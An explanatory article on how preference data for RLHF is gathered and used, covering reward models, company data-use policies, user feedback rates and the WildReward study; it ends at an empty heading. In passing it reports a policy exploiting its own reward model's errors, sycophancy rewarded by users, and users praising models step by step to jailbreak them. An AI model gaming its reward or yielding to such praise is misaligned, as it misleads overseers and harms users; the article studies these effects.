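# How conversation length, open-endedness and user mix shape the preference data used in RLHF

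## How judgments of conversations train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model is first trained to predict text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. This training isn't enough to make a good assistant, because a likely continuation of a question may be false or irrelevant. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer that works for every request, but most people can compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

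The technique is older than chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short video clips of a software agent at work and chose the clip they preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, and called the result InstructGPT. Annotators, who were paid to judge responses, preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. As of 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers use programs to check mathematical answers and reward the correct ones, and they use preference judgments where no such check exists. Some of those judgments now come from AI models, but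 the leading developers do not publish the proportion.

Human judgments come unevenly from different users and kinds of conversation. Most exchanges yield none, some yield many, and a small group of people can supply a large share. Whether this unevenness matters depends on how a judgment changes the model, which is easiest to see by following one conversation through the whole process.

### From a conversation to a comparison

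Suppose a tenant's heating has failed. She asks a chatbot for a letter to her landlord, then asks for a firmer version, then asks what she can do if he ignores it. A turn is one user message and the model's response to it, so this conversation has three turns.

At the third turn, the system generates two candidate responses. Response *a* asks which country the user lives in and gives two steps that apply almost anywhere. Response *b* lists eight steps, some of which may not apply to her. Both respond to the same context *x*, which is her three messages and the two earlier responses. Someone picks *a*. The record of that choice is called a comparison, and it contains the context, the chosen response and the rejected one.

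Preference data leaves out much of what the judge thought. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let annotators using Anthropic's interface say how strongly they preferred a response, but then dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. The label "chosen" also means only that the judge preferred a response to the alternative. If both answers to a tenant's legal question get the law wrong, one still goes into the data as the better response.

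The number of comparisons per conversation depends on the collection procedure. In Bai and colleagues' interface, the annotator chose between two responses at every turn and continued from the chosen one, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar procedure, after which Meta split each conversation into one training example per turn, each with the earlier dialogue attached. The tenant's conversation would become three examples this way, but only one if the annotator judged just the last response.

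### The reward model

A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it reads a context and a response and returns a single number, the score *r*. To fit it, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise contests:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

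The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, and Bai and colleagues equate one point of reward with about 174 Elo points.

A probability of 0.73 is a fairly mild preference. If two people each independently chose *a* with that probability, they would agree only 61% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so people often disagree in real data too.

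Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable. The loss on one comparison, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model initially scores the eight-step list one point above the chosen response, which asks about the country. It then gives the actual choice a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The update raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the list. If training eventually reverses the gap, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Each update pushes on the gap in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of the actual choice, so a comparison the model predicts poorly has more effect than one it already predicts well.

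The tenant's comparison also changes the scores of conversations she had no part in, because the same network scores them all. An update that favours a clarifying question here will probably favour clarifying questions in other people's conversations too. Reward models are used because they generalise in this way, but this also means that one person's taste can affect the scores of everyone's conversations, since neither the formula nor the loss contains a term for who made the choice. The loss is an average over comparisons, so a person who supplies a hundred of them has a hundred times the weight of a person who supplies one.

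The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that every predicted choice therefore stays the same when both scores change by the same amount, if that amount depends only on the context. Comparisons thus contain no direct information about whether the tenant's conversation went better than somebody else's. A rating, meaning a judgment such as a thumbs-up on a single response, at least bears on that question.

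Bai and colleagues tested how well the scores predict annotators' choices. Reward models fitted only to judgments of helpfulness were very well calibrated on held-out comparisons. When the score gap implied a 73% chance that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring response, they preferred it about 73% of the time. Calibration was worse at high scores, where the data contained few examples, and the next stage of training pushes the language model towards those scores.

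### The policy

The language model that developers are training to score well is called the policy, written π. It starts as a copy of a reference model, π_ref, which has usually already learned from example answers. In each step of training the policy receives a context and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can go. The objective is

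$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward over contexts *x* from a collection *D* and responses *y* from the policy. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, and the coefficient β sets how strongly. This movement is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the starting model's, averaged over the policy's own responses.

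This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by exp(*r*/β), then divided by *Z(x)* so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model answers the tenant with *a* 20% of the time and with *b* 80% of the time, and the reward model scores *a* one point higher. The share of *a* rises to 40% with β at 1, to 65% with β at 0.5, and to more than 99.9% with β at 0.1. A mild preference or skew in the data can thus become near-uniform behaviour in the model.

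Real training runs do not necessarily reach this solution. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. At that value the exact solution would be very extreme, so in practice the policy is presumably limited by when training stops. They also showed why stopping matters. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. Up to about 150,000 training samples, both reward models scored the policy as improving. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors particular to its own reward model.

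The mix of conversations enters the objective through the comparisons used to fit *r* and again through *D*, the contexts used to train the policy. The contexts in *D* need no human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues fitted their reward model to 33,000 prompts, some from customers and some from annotators, but trained the policy on 31,000 prompts from customers alone. Bai and colleagues trained theirs on 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and another 369,000 written by a language model. A kind of conversation can therefore be rare in the comparisons but common in *D*, or the reverse.

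In this standard form, the policy's task ends after one response. The context is fixed in advance, and, as Lambert points out, the response does not determine the next prompt. The policy is scored on its answer to the tenant's third message, but it gets no extra reward for writing a first letter good enough to make that message unnecessary.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the exact solution so that a response's reward is β times the logarithm of π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*), plus a term that depends only on the context. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can use the remaining expression in the same loss and train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. PPO and DPO differ in practice, but with either method the trained policy depends on who supplied the comparisons.

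Developers usually repeat this process several times, because judgments of an old model's responses are a poor guide to a new model's responses. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the responses improved, annotators marked a growing share of pairs as nearly equal.

### Who writes, who judges and who uses

The tenant's example did not specify who "someone" was. Projects differ in who writes the prompts, who judges the responses, and who later uses the trained model.

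| Source of the data | Who writes the prompt | Who judges the responses | Who later uses the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Mostly OpenAI's customers, some annotators | About 40 contractors | Customers and their own users |
| Bai and colleagues | An annotator | The same annotator | Users of an assistant |
| A thumbs-up in a chat product | A user | The same user | All users of the product |

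When one person writes the prompt and another judges the responses, the judge has to guess what the writer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators, who had only the text of the prompt, could misread a customer's intention. An annotator might well prefer the eight-step list for its thoroughness when the tenant, in a cold flat, wants one phone number. Having one person do both removes the guesswork, but an annotator who writes about a broken boiler in order to get paid probably doesn't have one, and will not find out whether the advice works.

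Lambert raises another concern, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, that people who judge replies to their own messages may reward sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of truth). Using a separate judge would help, but it makes long conversations awkward to collect, because the writer needs an answer before sending the next message. NVIDIA's dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) works around this by using conversations that real users had already finished. Models wrote new responses for the intermediate turns, and three to five annotators per example compared two candidate responses for the last turn. As a result, a user's second message may be replying to a response the annotators never saw.

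The judge's identity may make little difference. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for annotators whose choices were in the training data. The loss was small, but all five groups were hired through the same process and followed the same instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well contractors' judgments match those of an end user such as a tenant. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert still lists the transfer from workplace judgments to end users as an open question.

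### Two meanings of length

"Length" can refer to the number of turns in a conversation or the number of tokens in a response, and conversations with more turns don't always have longer responses. In the Llama 3 preference data, general English conversations had the most turns, averaging 4.1, with 271 tokens per response. Coding conversations averaged 3.2 turns and 463 tokens per response, and multilingual ones averaged 1.8 turns and 421 tokens. The number of tokens per training example depends on both kinds of length, since an example usually includes the earlier dialogue. Meta reports that the examples for Llama 2 grew longer from batch to batch because it deliberately collected more conversations with several turns.

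Conversation length and response length also enter the Bradley–Terry formula differently. Both candidate responses share the same context, so a bonus for long conversations would cancel out of every comparison, but a bonus for long responses would not, because one candidate can be longer than the other. A reward model can therefore learn verbosity bias, the tendency of judges to favour the wordier answer, from single-turn data alone.

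## Which conversations reach paid annotators

The tenant's conversation could yield three comparisons, but only if somebody judges it. Before a paid annotator can do so, the company that runs the chatbot needs permission to use the conversation. The company must then select it from a very large number of others, keep it after removing duplicates and personal information, and assign it to an annotator. Each step excludes some kinds of users more than others. The excluded users still get the trained model, but their conversations aren't used to train the reward model.

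### Permission

Suppose the tenant has a personal ChatGPT account. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, data sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. She can turn it off, but only for new conversations, or use a temporary chat, which OpenAI doesn't train on. People who never open the settings stay in the data. Those who opt out are probably more worried about privacy than most, and may have more sensitive things to discuss.

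Anthropic asks users whether it may train Claude on their chats. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that people on the Free, Pro and Max plans had to opt in or out by 28 September 2025 to keep using Claude. Anthropic later moved the start of the policy to 8 October. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, users who opt in also share coding sessions from their personal accounts. These sessions can be much longer than ordinary chats. Incognito chats are excluded whatever the setting. Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models that enforce its usage policy, even if the user opted out.

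Google's equivalent setting in the Gemini app is Keep Activity. While it is on, Google may train its models on a user's chats and pass some of them to human reviewers, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

None of the three companies trains on business customers' conversations by default. If a letting agent asks about the same broken boiler through an employer's account, that conversation is left out unless the employer has agreed to share data. This excludes a lot of professional use, but not the work people do on personal accounts.

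The rules for an application programming interface (API), which developers use to build a model into their own products, exclude a different group. If the tenant had used a housing charity's chatbot built on OpenAI's API, the charity would have decided whether to share her conversation. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, sharing is off by default, and only an organisation's owner can turn it on. Some organisations that turn it on get up to 11 million free tokens a day across two groups of models. This offer probably appeals most to developers with small budgets and little confidential material, so the API traffic shared with OpenAI is unlikely to be typical.

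Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, human reviewers may read and annotate what developers send through the free service, but Google doesn't use paid traffic to improve its products. Developers can switch to the paid service by prepaying as little as $5, according to Google's *Billing* page. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the paid-tier data rules also cover free use, and developers with users in those countries must use the paid service. The data available for annotation therefore comes from free use elsewhere, and presumably contains many prompts from people trying out an idea.

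| Company | Personal accounts | Business accounts | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on chats unless the user opts out | No training by default | No training unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | May train on chats if the user agrees | No training by default | No training by default |
| Google | May train on chats while Keep Activity is on | No training without permission | May use free traffic outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, but not paid traffic |

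### What a feedback click sends

If a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the conversation can still be used for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on the entire conversation in that case. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists feedback as a ground for using a conversation, separate from the user's general permission. Anthropic also stores the entire conversation.

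If the tenant clicks thumbs-down on the third answer, she therefore also sends both versions of her letter. A user who clicks after 40 turns sends far more text than one who clicks after a single question, although each has judged only one response. Under Google's rule, a user who submits feedback while Keep Activity is off also shares the last 24 hours of chats, so someone who has talked to Gemini all day about several subjects shares all of them with one click.

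Because of these exceptions, the data includes some conversations from people who value their privacy, but only those in which something prompted them to leave feedback. There are probably few of these, since few users leave feedback at all.

Employers can stop users from submitting feedback in some products. Anthropic does not train on conversations from its commercial products by default, but it can train on those that users submit as feedback, according to *Is my data used for model training?* (the commercial article, not the consumer one with the same title). The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can disable the feedback button. Google uses feedback from Workspace, its suite for organisations, to fix bugs and track satisfaction, but not to train the models behind the suite's AI features. In OpenAI's API Playground, a web page where developers try out models, an organisation that enables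 feedback gets a thumbs-down button, so the conversations submitted this way would be mostly complaints.

### Sampling and filtering

A developer with permission to train on a conversation may never have a person judge it. The developer might use the tenant's messages as context for reinforcement learning, with no human label, or use the whole exchange as ordinary training text. Data-use policies generally cover all these uses with one word, "training" or "improving".

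Google says its human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, assess whether the responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. The assessment is closer to a rating than to a comparison. Google could create a comparison by marking the suggested response as chosen and the original as rejected, but it doesn't say whether it does this. It also doesn't say how large the subset is or how it selects the chats.

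The sampling method greatly affects whose conversations reach annotators. Suppose the only other user is a novelist with ten conversations of 30 turns each, while the tenant has one conversation of three turns. If the developer first picks a user at random, the tenant has a 50% chance of selection. Her chance falls to 1 in 11, or about 9%, if the developer picks a conversation at random, and to 3 in 303, or about 1%, if the developer picks a turn at random. All three methods are random, and a developer who hadn't thought about heavy users could easily choose the second or third.

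Filters for personal information come next. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training datasets, and Anthropic uses tools to filter or obfuscate sensitive data. Whether a developer filters or obfuscates could affect which requests stay in the data. The tenant's letter contains her name, her address and her landlord's name. If the developer masks these details, the model can still learn something about letters from it. If the developer drops every conversation that contains such details, letters, CVs and questions about medical records will become rarer in the data, while questions about Python will hardly be affected.

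Anthropic also separates chats from user IDs before using them, and Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects privacy but makes heavy users harder to notice. Someone who receives 100 unlinked conversations can't tell whether they came from 100 people or from one. A developer could solve this by limiting each user's share before removing the IDs, or by replacing each ID with a random code. Neither company's policy mentions such a step.

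### InstructGPT's prompts

Current policies set out what companies may do with conversations, but InstructGPT is still one of the best-documented cases of what a company actually did. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from OpenAI's Playground, where a recurring notice told customers that OpenAI could use their data for training. They used no data from customers' production traffic, so pupils' questions to a homework helper built on GPT-3 could not enter the data, though its developers' Playground experiments could.

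The Playground prompts also depended on earlier work by annotators. People rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text. OpenAI therefore asked annotators to write prompts for the first InstructGPT models. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some followed uses that customers had described when applying for API access. Customers then tried the resulting models in the Playground, and their prompts went into the later data. These customers already had access and knew roughly what the model was good at.

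Ouyang and colleagues then removed prompts that shared a long beginning with another prompt. This mainly helps with templates. A developer who tests one long instruction on 500 product descriptions sends 500 prompts that contain about one idea. The filter would also shrink conversations. To continue an exchange in the Playground, a user would normally add to the earlier text, so each new prompt would begin with the whole of the previous one. Perhaps only one of the tenant's three turns would survive, so at this stage a long conversation would count for little more than a single question.

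OpenAI capped each user ID at 200 prompts when it built the InstructGPT datasets. The reward model dataset contained 33,000 prompts, so no account could supply more than about 0.6% of it. Without the cap, a customer who had sent 10,000 prompts could have supplied almost a third of a dataset that size. Contributions can still be very uneven, since one account may supply 200 prompts and another only one. The cap also applies to accounts rather than people, and it doesn't limit how many customers can ask for the same kind of thing.

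Finally, OpenAI split the data by user, so that nobody whose prompts were in the training set also appeared in the validation or test set. If it had split the data by prompt, a model could have scored well by learning the habits of a few active customers whose prompts were also in the test set. The main results for InstructGPT come from customers whose prompts it had not trained on, but they were still Playground users, so the test gives no direct evidence about people using finished products.

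Annotators sorted the surviving prompts for the reward model by use:

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarisation | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

Most prompts in the InstructGPT dataset were open-ended requests. Generation (writing something new, such as a short story) and brainstorming together made up about 57%. Chat accounted for only one prompt in twelve, so InstructGPT, the model that did most to establish RLHF, was trained mainly on single requests.

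Some evidence suggests that the choice of prompts affected the result. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. They compared these models with a baseline trained on about 13,000 prompts with example answers by annotators. On customers' prompts, annotators preferred the FLAN model to the baseline 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model 26.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning can't explain the gap, because none of the three models had gone through it. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the gap to the public collections, which they say favour tasks with answers that a program can check, such as classification, and contain too little variety. That seems right, but the baseline also had the advantage of learning from answers written by OpenAI's own annotators, and annotators from the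 same team judged the models.

### InstructGPT's annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. If the contractors had shared the 33,000 prompts equally, each would have judged more than 800. OpenAI chose them with a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful text. It gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

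Annotators also filtered the prompts, because OpenAI asked them to skip any where the task was very unclear. This is reasonable, since judging answers to an incomprehensible request produces mostly noise. But it meant the reward model was trained on fewer of the vague, half-finished messages for which a clarifying question would be the best response. Over 96% of the dataset was in English, so the model's behaviour in other languages was based on very few judgments.

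OpenAI also hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors, without the screening test, and used none of their judgments in training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group, and its members agreed with each other slightly more often, on 77% of comparisons against 73%. The screening test therefore seems to have made little difference to the overall result. But GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction at all, so annotators could easily agree that InstructGPT was better while disagreeing about how long or how cautious an answer should be.

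OpenAI's instructions also affected which responses annotators preferred. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, OpenAI told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore prefer one response in training and the other in evaluation because the instructions differed.

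Ouyang and colleagues say their model follows the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mainly the annotators and OpenAI's researchers, and they don't claim that it reflects human values in general. Customers influenced which requests the model was trained on, and the annotators decided which answers were better, following rules the researchers had written.

### AI judges and unpublished shares

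A developer can also replace the annotator with a language model. The developer gives the model a context, two responses and a written principle, and asks which response fits the principle better. The answer becomes a comparison that enters the reward model's loss in exactly the same way as a human one. Anthropic says it uses a set of such principles, which it calls a constitution, to judge Claude's outputs. One of them is: "Please choose the response that is most respectful of everyone's privacy."

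Forty people can judge only so many prompts, but an AI judge can label every conversation that a developer has permission to use, plus any number generated by another model. The supply of annotators is then no longer the main limit, and the mix of contexts depends more on the permission rules and the developer's sampling. An AI judge could also read the tenant's entire conversation at every turn, which would be tedious and expensive work for a person.

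People still influence the labels indirectly. They write the AI judge's principles, and the judge may have learned from human comparisons, so those annotators' tastes and errors can spread to conversations they never saw. Among 40 annotators, some individual quirks will cancel out, but a single AI judge biased toward long lists will apply that bias to every comparison, and collecting more of its judgments won't remove it.

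Outsiders can't easily tell how far AI judges have replaced people at the largest companies. Anthropic lists four sources of training data that may contain personal information: public internet text, datasets from other businesses, data from users or crowd workers, and chats that users have allowed it to use. It gives no amounts, and the list covers all of Claude's training, so it doesn't show how much any source contributes to preference data. OpenAI confirms that it improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations, but it gives no figure either. Google confirms that people review some chats, but doesn't say how many.

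None of these three companies' policies gives the shares of comparisons that come from users, hired annotators and AI models, or the share of eligible conversations that a person ever judges. The tenant can find out whether a company may use her conversation, but not whether anyone used it.

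## The feedback users leave, and how rarely they leave it

Companies can also get judgments from the people who use their products, without paying annotators. Users give explicit feedback when they rate a response with a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart, or when they compare two responses shown side by side and pick the better one. Companies can get implicit feedback by inferring from a user's next message what the user thought of the previous response.

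The tenant's request for a firmer letter suggests that the first one was too mild. Her question about what to do if the landlord ignores the letter is harder to interpret, because she may have liked the second letter or decided to fix it herself. After the third answer she closes the window, and the company learns nothing about that answer unless she presses a feedback button, which she probably won't do.

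### Reaction buttons

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers. Users clicked on about 200 of roughly 36,200 turns, or 0.6%. The clicks came from about 120 conversations, 2% of the total. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give thumbs feedback, and Meta's rate for reactions is about 0.1%. These percentages have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable. For example, someone who clicks once in 100 conversations counts as a user who leaves feedback, but barely changes the share of turns that have any.

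Most of the ratings users leave are positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined monthly samples of 42,857 rated interactions with Claude, of which 75.7% received a thumbs-up in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. It warns that these users chose to leave feedback and that the interactions they rate may differ from ordinary use.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating also applies to only one response. The Bradley–Terry loss requires a chosen response and a rejected one, so a developer who has only these ratings must use a different loss or generate a second response.

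### Why one-turn conversations give no next-message feedback

In a conversation with *n* turns, only *n* − 1 user messages follow a response, so a single-turn conversation has none. *Reading Between the Lines* could look for satisfaction or frustration in about 83% of user messages in Cider Chat, while only 0.6% of turns had clicks. The other 17% of messages opened a conversation, so they had no response to react to. About a third of the conversations had only one turn and so contributed no usable messages.

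Longer conversations also lose their last response, but it makes up a smaller share of the conversation. The tenant's three turns give two messages to learn from, while each of the novelist's 30-turn conversations gives 29.

The missing responses are not a random sample either. A user may leave without typing anything because the answer was exactly right or because they have given up. This kind of data will therefore contain few simple questions that the model answers on the first attempt and many tasks that take several attempts.

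Some next messages are easy to interpret. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model says yes and then adds that water is wet, and the user complains about the extra words. The method in that paper needs no button and no second response. It calculates the probability of each token *y<sub>i</sub>* in the original answer twice, once from the original context *x* alone and once with the user's complaint *o* added:

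$$\log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

If the complaint makes a token less likely, the difference is negative and training discourages that token. In this example, that should happen to the unwanted extra words but not to the "yes".

Many messages are less clear as feedback. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for personalising a model from a user's past conversations, assumes only that users who intervene are, on average, trying to get a response they will like better. It allows for follow-ups that simply move the task forward and for goals that change along the way.

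### WildReward

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' next messages alone, without human comparisons. Their conversations came from WildChat, a public dataset of chats with OpenAI's GPT models. People got free access to the models in exchange for sharing their logs, so WildChat probably underrepresents people who are careful about privacy. Peng and colleagues kept only English and Chinese conversations, and dropped requests that depended on images, tools or outside documents, requests of fewer than five words, and requests with more than 20 turns of history.

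They then sampled 10,000 responses, each with the user's next message, and used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to classify each message. About 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers checked 200 by hand and found that about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous response.

The feedback in users' next messages is therefore almost the opposite of the ratings from Claude's buttons, about three-quarters of which were positive. The products and users differ, but effort probably explains much of the gap. Dissatisfied users have to type something to get a better answer, while satisfied users have no practical reason to type anything, though some will click a button.

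To build the training set, Peng and colleagues used five levels of satisfaction:

| Level | Example of a next message | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "What is the formula for X?" | None (dropped) |
| Positive engagement | "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" | 3 |
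| Explicit satisfaction | "Perfect answer." | 4 |

Positive feedback was so rare that they also relabelled neutral messages as positive if they closely resembled a positive one within two turns. This added about 12,310 examples and made the positive group 29% larger. After dropping the remaining neutral messages, they had about 186,000 instances.

By these figures, roughly 55,000 of the instances, or 29%, were positive. In the original sample, only about one in 18 non-neutral messages was positive. The share of positive instances in the training data thus depends heavily on how the researchers defined and searched for approval.

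Some of the labels may also reflect the classifier's assessment of the response rather than the user's. The instructions for gpt-oss-120b are to rely on strong evidence in the user's message, but they also let it resolve unclear cases by judging the quality of the response itself. In those cases, a good response could get a 3 and a poor one a 1.

The loss treats the four labels as an ordered scale. For each response, the reward model estimates three probabilities: that the label *y* is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is

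$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P(y>k) + \mathbb{1}(y\le k)\log\big(1-P(y>k)\big)\Big]$$

where the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the three estimates are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. If the user's message showed positive engagement, a label of 3, the loss is 0.72. If the user rejected the response outright, a label of 1, the loss is 3.32, and training pushes all three estimates down. The final score is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities, which here gives 2.6.

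This ordinal loss doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. It also puts every response on one scale, so scores from different conversations can be compared. But like the Bradley–Terry loss, it has no term for who gave the feedback. A user who complains about everything and one who never complains can produce different labels for equally good answers, and the reward model can only attribute the difference to the answers.

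The 8-billion-parameter WildReward beat all eight conventional reward models on RM-Bench Hard, which tests whether a reward model picks the correct response when superficial style favours the wrong one. WildReward scored 69.7%, and the best conventional model scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, WildReward scored 86.0%, against 95.1% for the best conventional model.

### The 572 refusals

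When a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, the user often complains. A simple classifier counts the complaint as evidence of a bad response. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b check the negative examples for justified refusals and corrected about 572 labels, around 0.3% of the dataset.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter version without this correction. Its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on sensitive prompts where the refusal should score higher, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts where the helpful answer should score higher. With the uncorrected labels, the reward model favoured answering over refusing for almost any request. A few hundred labels presumably had this effect because refusals were rare, so those labels made up much of the training data on refusals.

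Simply rewarding the responses users praise can also push a model toward going along with inappropriate requests. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) scored the toxicity of user messages from two datasets. From each, they took 1,000 messages that led to positive feedback, 1,000 that led to negative feedback and 1,000 at random. In both datasets, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate requests. Some users were trying to jailbreak the model, or get it to ignore its safety rules, and praised each step to encourage the next.

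### More users, same amount of data

Peng and colleagues also tested whether it matters how many people the labels come from. They built pairs of datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. At every size they tried, the reward model trained on data from more users did better on the standard difficulty level of RM-Bench.

They attribute this to the diversity of the feedback. That's plausible, since a hundred labels from one person all reflect the same tastes and habits. But more users also bring more varied requests, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Either way, a developer who counts only labels will overestimate the value of a dataset from a few heavy users.

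### Why estimates of feedback differ so much

Liu and colleagues found far more feedback than Peng and colleagues did. They read 109 conversations in full and labelled every user message after the first. The conversations came from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset from a site where people compare and evaluate models. After they excluded one LMSYS conversation with a labelling error, the share of messages containing feedback was as follows:

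| User message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Most of this feedback was negative. Rates may be higher in later turns because satisfied users leave early, so the conversations that reach a fifth turn include many in which the user is still trying to fix something. People don't necessarily become more critical as a conversation goes on. Long conversations also supply much of the data. In the WildChat sample, almost half of all messages after the first turn come from the fifth turn onwards.

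Across all turns, 92% of the WildChat messages contained feedback, whereas Peng and colleagues' classifier found it in 18%. Much of the gap comes from how feedback is defined. Liu and colleagues count a message as negative feedback if the user rephrases the request or asks for something missing from the response. One of their examples is a user who asks the model to label the *y*-axis of a plot. Peng and colleagues count a follow-up question as neutral unless it clearly signals approval or disapproval. The tenant's request for a firmer letter would probably count as feedback under Liu and colleagues' definition, but could easily be neutral under Peng and colleagues'.

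Sampling also affects these rates. The LMSYS conversations came from a 2024 collection in which Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend had already marked feedback, so high rates are to be expected there. Liu and colleagues chose the WildChat conversations at random, but used only 34, of which 29 reached a fourth turn. Peng and colleagues sampled 10,000 separate messages and left out the longest histories.

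Finally, people labeled Liu and colleagues' data, while a model instructed to choose "neutral" when in doubt labeled Peng and colleagues' data. Automatic detection can miss a lot of feedback. When Liu and colleagues gave their definitions and some worked examples to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, it found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked. Of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback.

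In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) got an even lower figure from an earlier version of WildChat. They gave GPT-4 nine criteria for satisfaction, such as gratitude and praise, and nine for dissatisfaction, such as requests for revision and complaints about factual errors. GPT-4 flagged 1.3% of utterances as satisfied and 4.4% as dissatisfied. Estimates from largely the same source therefore range from about 6% to 92%, so a claim that users "often" or "rarely" give feedback means little without a definition of feedback.

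### Whether next-message feedback improves a model

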